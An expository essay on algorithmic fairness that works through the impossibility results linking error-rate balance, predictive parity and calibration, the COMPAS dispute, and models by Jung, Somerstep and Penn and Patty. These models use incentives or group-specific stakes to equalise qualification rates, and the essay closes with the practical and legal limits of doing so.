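In the earlier example with 100 applicants from each of two groups, the lender satisfied error-rate balance but not predictive parity, because half of group A was qualified and only a fifth of group B. The formula for *predictive value* (PPV), the share of approved people who are qualified, shows why the two measures conflict. If $\pi$ is a group's qualification rate,

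$$\text{PPV}=\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}.$$

The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{PPV}}{1-\text{PPV}}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}.$$

The odds that an approved applicant is qualified equal the odds for their whole group multiplied by TPR/FPR, which for this lender is 80%/10%, or 8. The odds go from 1:1 to 8:1 in group A and from 1:4 to 2:1 in group B. Because the groups start with different odds, multiplying both by the same number can't make them equal.

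This argument treats qualification rates as fixed. But people who can become qualified will do so if it improves their chances enough, so a decision-maker may be able to bring the groups' rates together.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Chouldechova used a version of this formula to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups.

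Both findings were correct. In the data, from Broward County in Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The odds of reoffending were therefore about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. If a high-risk score means the same in both groups, the ratio of false to true positive rates must also be 1.6 times as high for black defendants, wherever the cut-off lies. ("Positive" here means reoffending.)

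Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that state a probability. They want scores to be *calibrated* in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% are positive. They also want positive people to have the same average score in both groups, and negative people likewise. Let $p$ be the share of a group that is positive, $y$ the average score of its positive members and $x$ that of its negative members. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to $p$, so

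$$p\,y+(1-p)\,x=p,\quad\text{or}\quad(1-p)\,x=p\,(1-y).$$

If $x$ and $y$ are the same in two groups but the base rate $p$ differs, the only solution is $x=0$ and $y=1$, which means perfect prediction. Otherwise, a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The result doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also covers human judges.

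Unequal base rates also make demographic parity incompatible with equal error rates, as long as the classifier does better than chance. If the error rates are equal, the group with the larger share of qualified members has the higher approval rate. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, therefore recommends comparing base rates before relying on demographic parity, which many legal and professional frameworks have adopted.

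### A court that wants to reduce crime

Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, were among the first to ask what happens to these measures when base rates respond to the rule. In their model, a court sees noisy evidence about each person and wants as little crime as possible. People commit a crime if what they gain by it, relative to the penalty, exceeds

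$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR},$$

the amount by which committing a crime raises their chance of conviction. The groups differ in what people gain, perhaps because one has fewer legal jobs open to it. But the evidence depends only on what a person did.

The court minimises crime in each group by making this difference as large as possible. To do this, it convicts whenever the evidence is more likely if the person is guilty than if they are innocent. That cut-off doesn't depend on what people gain from crime, so both groups have the same cut-off and the same error rates.

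Suppose the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for guilty people and 0 for innocent ones. A cut-off of 0.5 deters crime most, because committing a crime then raises the chance of conviction by 38 percentage points. A court might instead convict whenever guilt is more likely than not, given the evidence and the crime rate in the person's group. If that rate is 20% in one group and 30% in the other, the cut-offs are about 1.9 and 1.3, and committing a crime raises the chance of conviction by only 16 and 28 points. Group crime rates help the court guess who is guilty, but individuals can't change them, so using them weakens deterrence.

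However, the cut-off of 0.5 convicts 31% of innocent people. In Jung and colleagues' model, the court's only reason to avoid wrongful convictions is that they weaken deterrence. A court that also minded wrongful convictions for their own sake could want different cut-offs for the two groups.

The court achieves error-rate balance but not predictive parity, because one group still commits more crime. If the evidence is equally good for both groups, the court can equalise crime rates only by deterring the more law-abiding group less, which adds crime. Equalising crime rates does better than equalising deterrence only if the evidence is sufficiently better for the group more inclined to crime.

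The main result also assumes that the court sees evidence about both groups at the same rate, and that the evidence means the same thing in each. Jung and colleagues think neither is likely to hold exactly. They relax the first assumption by letting police choose whom to search. The best rule then still equalises error rates among the people searched. If the evidence is noisier for one group, the best rule generally equalises none of the usual fairness measures.

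### Rewarding different skills in different groups

Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, try to meet all the usual measures at once by making the groups equally qualified. They first show that an employer who hires by applying a cut-off to a single assessment can't do this. Suppose the assessment is equally accurate for both groups and the wage is the same, but one group starts with less skill or finds skills harder to acquire. Equal error rates then require the same cut-off for everyone, which leaves the advantaged group more qualified. In a version of Coate and Loury's model where qualifying is harder for one group throughout, the employer can satisfy all the measures only if nobody becomes qualified, which it could achieve by hiring at random.

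An employer that scores several skills has more options. Suppose four skills add equally to productivity. Workers can improve skills 1 and 2 but not 3 and 4, and they benefit from every point of their score. Groups X and Y start with the same skills, but improving takes members of Y twice as much effort. The employer can score X on skills 1, 3 and 4, and Y on skills 1, 2 and 3. Workers in X then improve skill 1 by one unit, and workers in Y improve skills 1 and 2 by half a unit each. Average productivity rises by one unit in both groups. Since each score includes three of the four skills, it is also equally informative about both groups, and all the usual fairness measures are equal between them.

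Somerstep and colleagues prove that many such rules exist when there are enough skills of both kinds. They suggest that a technology firm could use this approach to employ more women in technical jobs while treating men and women fairly. But a worker in group X gets no credit for excelling at skill 2, while a worker in group Y with the same skills does. They define "equal treatment" as equal statistics for the groups, so a firm could satisfy it and still judge two equally skilled people differently because one is a man and the other a woman.

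The employer must also know how workers will respond. The researchers gave their algorithm this information in a simulation where the groups differed in both starting skills and costs. The algorithm came close to equality on new workers but didn't reach it.

### Raising the stakes for one group

In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) use a two-step method that changes the consequences of the decision instead of the skills it rewards.

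The first step equalises error rates by adding randomness. Suppose 70% of qualified people and 30% of unqualified people in group X pass a test. The test works better for group Y, where the figures are 90% and 10%. In X, the decision-maker approves everyone who passes and no one who fails. In Y, it approves three quarters of those who pass and a quarter of those who fail, chosen at random. The true positive rate in Y is then 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 70%, and the false positive rate is 30%, just as in X.

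The second step sets the stakes separately for each group. As in the earlier investment models, people become qualified if it costs them less than the stakes multiplied by TPR − FPR. That difference is now the same in both groups, so the decision-maker can use the stakes to move one group's qualification rate without affecting the other's. Take Penn and Patty's first example, in which costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 in group X and 1 in group Y. (A negative cost means that someone would rather be qualified even without a reward.) With error rates of 70% and 30%, these are the results:

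| | Group X, stakes of 1 | Group Y, stakes of 1 | Group Y, stakes of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What qualifying is worth | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Qualification rate | 66% | 27% | 66% |
| Predictive value | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

With stakes of 3.5 for group Y, the classifier satisfies both error-rate balance and predictive parity. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which makes an exception for groups with equal qualification rates, as these groups now have. Penn and Patty prove that suitable stakes exist for any two groups, however much their costs or data quality differ. These stakes can always be chosen to satisfy *aligned incentives* as well, meaning that the classifier doesn't push any group's qualification rate below what it would be with no incentive.

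The decision-maker may have to give up *equal stakes*, the requirement that the same decision have the same consequences for everyone. Behaviour in the model depends only on the difference between the two outcomes, so a reward for approval and a fine of the same size for rejection have the same effect on qualification rates. But the choice between them matters to qualified people, who still have a 30% chance of rejection. If the fines are 1 for group X and 3.5 for group Y, a qualified member of X expects to pay 0.30 and a qualified member of Y 1.05. If these amounts are rewards instead, they expect to receive 0.70 and 2.45. A policy meant to help the disadvantaged group could therefore leave its qualified members better or worse off than those of the other group, with identical results on every statistical measure. Penn and Patty leave open how to choose between rewards and penalties.

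### When equal stakes are enough

In that example, a larger share of group X than of group Y can qualify at any given cost. With equal stakes and equal error rates, X will always have a larger qualified share, so equalising the two rates requires unequal stakes. But if some members of X find it much harder to qualify than almost anyone in Y, strong incentives might lead nearly everyone in Y to qualify and still leave part of X unqualified. At some lower level of stakes, both groups would then qualify at the same rate.

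Penn and Patty give an example of this and another in which the stakes have to be negative. The table shows all three examples, with the error rates from before and the stakes as they set them:

| Average cost (standard deviation) | Qualified with no incentive | Stakes | Qualified in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: 0 (1), Y: 1 (1) | X 50%, Y 16% | X 0, Y 2.5 | 50% |
| X: 0 (2), Y: 1 (1) | X 50%, Y 16% | 5 for both | 84% |
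| X: 0 (2), Y: −1 (1) | X 50%, Y 84% | −5 for both | 16% |

In the second row, everyone faces the same strong incentive and the qualification rate rises to 84% in both groups, which Penn and Patty call *lifting up*. In the last row, the two groups' rates are equal only at a negative cost, so the decision-maker has to make the "favourable" decision something people want to avoid. Becoming qualified then brings a penalty, and the rate falls to 16% in both groups, which they call *levelling down*. Error-rate balance, predictive parity and equal stakes all hold even though most people who used to be qualified no longer are, so Penn and Patty make aligned incentives a separate condition.

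A decision-maker can satisfy all four criteria if and only if equal shares of the two groups would qualify at some cost of zero or more. Penn and Patty point out that this isn't a rare coincidence, because a small change in either group's costs usually moves the point where the shares are equal only slightly. But the decision-maker has to find the right stakes. In the second row, stakes of 4 instead of 5 would leave the groups' rates at 79% and 73%.

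The meeting point may also be impractical to reach. If the standard deviation in group X were 1.1 instead of 2, the groups would meet only at a cost of 11. The stakes would then have to be 27.5 for everyone, and almost everyone in both groups would qualify. The condition holds in this case, but few institutions could offer rewards that large or would want to impose punishments that severe.

### Earlier attempts to equalise qualification rates

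Penn and Patty say that researchers in incentive-aware machine learning haven't studied how people's responses to incentives change group base rates, or used incentives to resolve the conflict between fairness measures. They cite Podimata's survey, which focuses on people who respond by changing their features, though some of those changes also improve the label.

Penn and Patty's claim is too broad if the field includes models in which people invest in becoming qualified. Coate and Loury modelled the effect of promotion rules on group qualification rates in 1993. Liu and colleagues compare outcomes partly by how *balanced* they are, meaning how close the groups' qualification rates are, and study subsidies for a disadvantaged group. Jung and colleagues treat equal crime rates as a fairness measure in its own right. Somerstep and colleagues had already used incentives to make conflicting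 measures compatible, as Penn and Patty acknowledge elsewhere in their paper. Penn and Patty's contribution is to do this using stakes, and to specify exactly when the stakes have to differ.

Other earlier work suggests why changing the decision rule alone may not be enough. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020) models people who gain or lose qualifications from one round to the next, with probabilities that depend on their group and the last decision about them. When these probabilities differ greatly between groups, no decision policy can equalise qualification rates. Making it easier to become or stay qualified always raises a group's long-run qualification rate in the model. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) likewise identifies conditions under which no cut-off policy leads to equality in the long run.

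Both results favour helping people to qualify. In Penn and Patty's first example, a subsidy of 1 for each member of group Y who qualifies would give them the same costs as group X. Equal stakes would then produce equal rates, and the same decision would have the same consequences for everyone. Penn and Patty prefer to adjust stakes because a decision-maker may not be able to observe or change people's costs. But their method also requires information about costs, at least at the group level.

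### Practical obstacles

If the average cost in group Y were really 1.5 instead of 1, stakes of 3.5 would bring its qualification rate to only 46% and its predictive value to 0.67 instead of 0.82. A decision-maker could correct the stakes by trial and error, but would need to know how many people in each group had become qualified, including those it rejected. It would also have to wait for people to respond, which might take years if qualifying means getting a degree.

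Adding randomness weakens the incentive to qualify. In the example, qualifying would have raised a group Y member's chance of approval by 80 percentage points under the more accurate test, but the lottery cuts this to 40. The decision-maker has to double the stakes to make up for the difference. The lottery also rejects some people who passed and approves others who failed. Penn and Patty describe their construction as a proof that a solution exists and don't recommend it for any particular use. The version in their proof approves half of all unqualified people.

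Higher stakes also make gaming more attractive. This model leaves gaming out, because people in it can improve their test results only by becoming qualified. Applicants who can raise a credit score by tricks at a cost of 0.01 per point would be willing to add up to 100 points for a loan worth 1, and up to 350 for one worth 3.5. If only group Y faces the higher stakes, its false positive rate is likely to rise and error-rate balance is likely to fail. Penn and Patty's *Classification in Equilibrium* allows for cheating, but it studies which rules a decision-maker would choose and doesn't try to reconcile these fairness measures.

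The method also works only if people can still change their behaviour when they learn about the rule. Penn and Patty have in mind behaviour such as paying taxes or following regulations, and they exclude medical diagnoses and past crimes. COMPAS, the score that made the conflict famous, fits this condition poorly because a defendant's label depends on what they do after receiving the score. Higher stakes therefore can't encourage defendants to earn a better score through that later conduct.

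### Would it be legal?

Both steps treat people differently because of their group, which American law often forbids when the groups are defined by race or sex. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits employers from varying pay or other terms of employment by race or sex. Since 1991 it has also prohibited them from adjusting employment test results, or using different cut-offs, on either basis. An employer that approved a quarter of the people who failed a test, but only in one racial group, would have trouble defending the practice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers every aspect of a credit transaction, so a lender couldn't normally offer one race better terms for the same decision. The Act makes an exception for some programmes that serve special social needs, if they meet standards set by the regulator.

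Penn and Patty cite *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 case in which the Supreme Court held that an employer must justify a neutral rule if it disproportionately excludes one race. They read the judgment as accepting that unequal treatment may sometimes be a suitable remedy. That reading is hard to reconcile with the judgment, in which the Court wrote that Congress had prohibited discriminatory preference for any group, minority or majority. In 2025, in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, the Court confirmed that people from majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard to prove discrimination under Title VII.

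Unequal stakes are much less controversial when the groups differ in income. Governments already pay some benefits only to people with low incomes, and some fines rise with the offender's earnings. A tax authority could use fines that rise with income to bring rich and poor taxpayers to the same rate of compliance. But these fines would not generally equalise compliance between races or sexes, because each group includes both rich and poor people.
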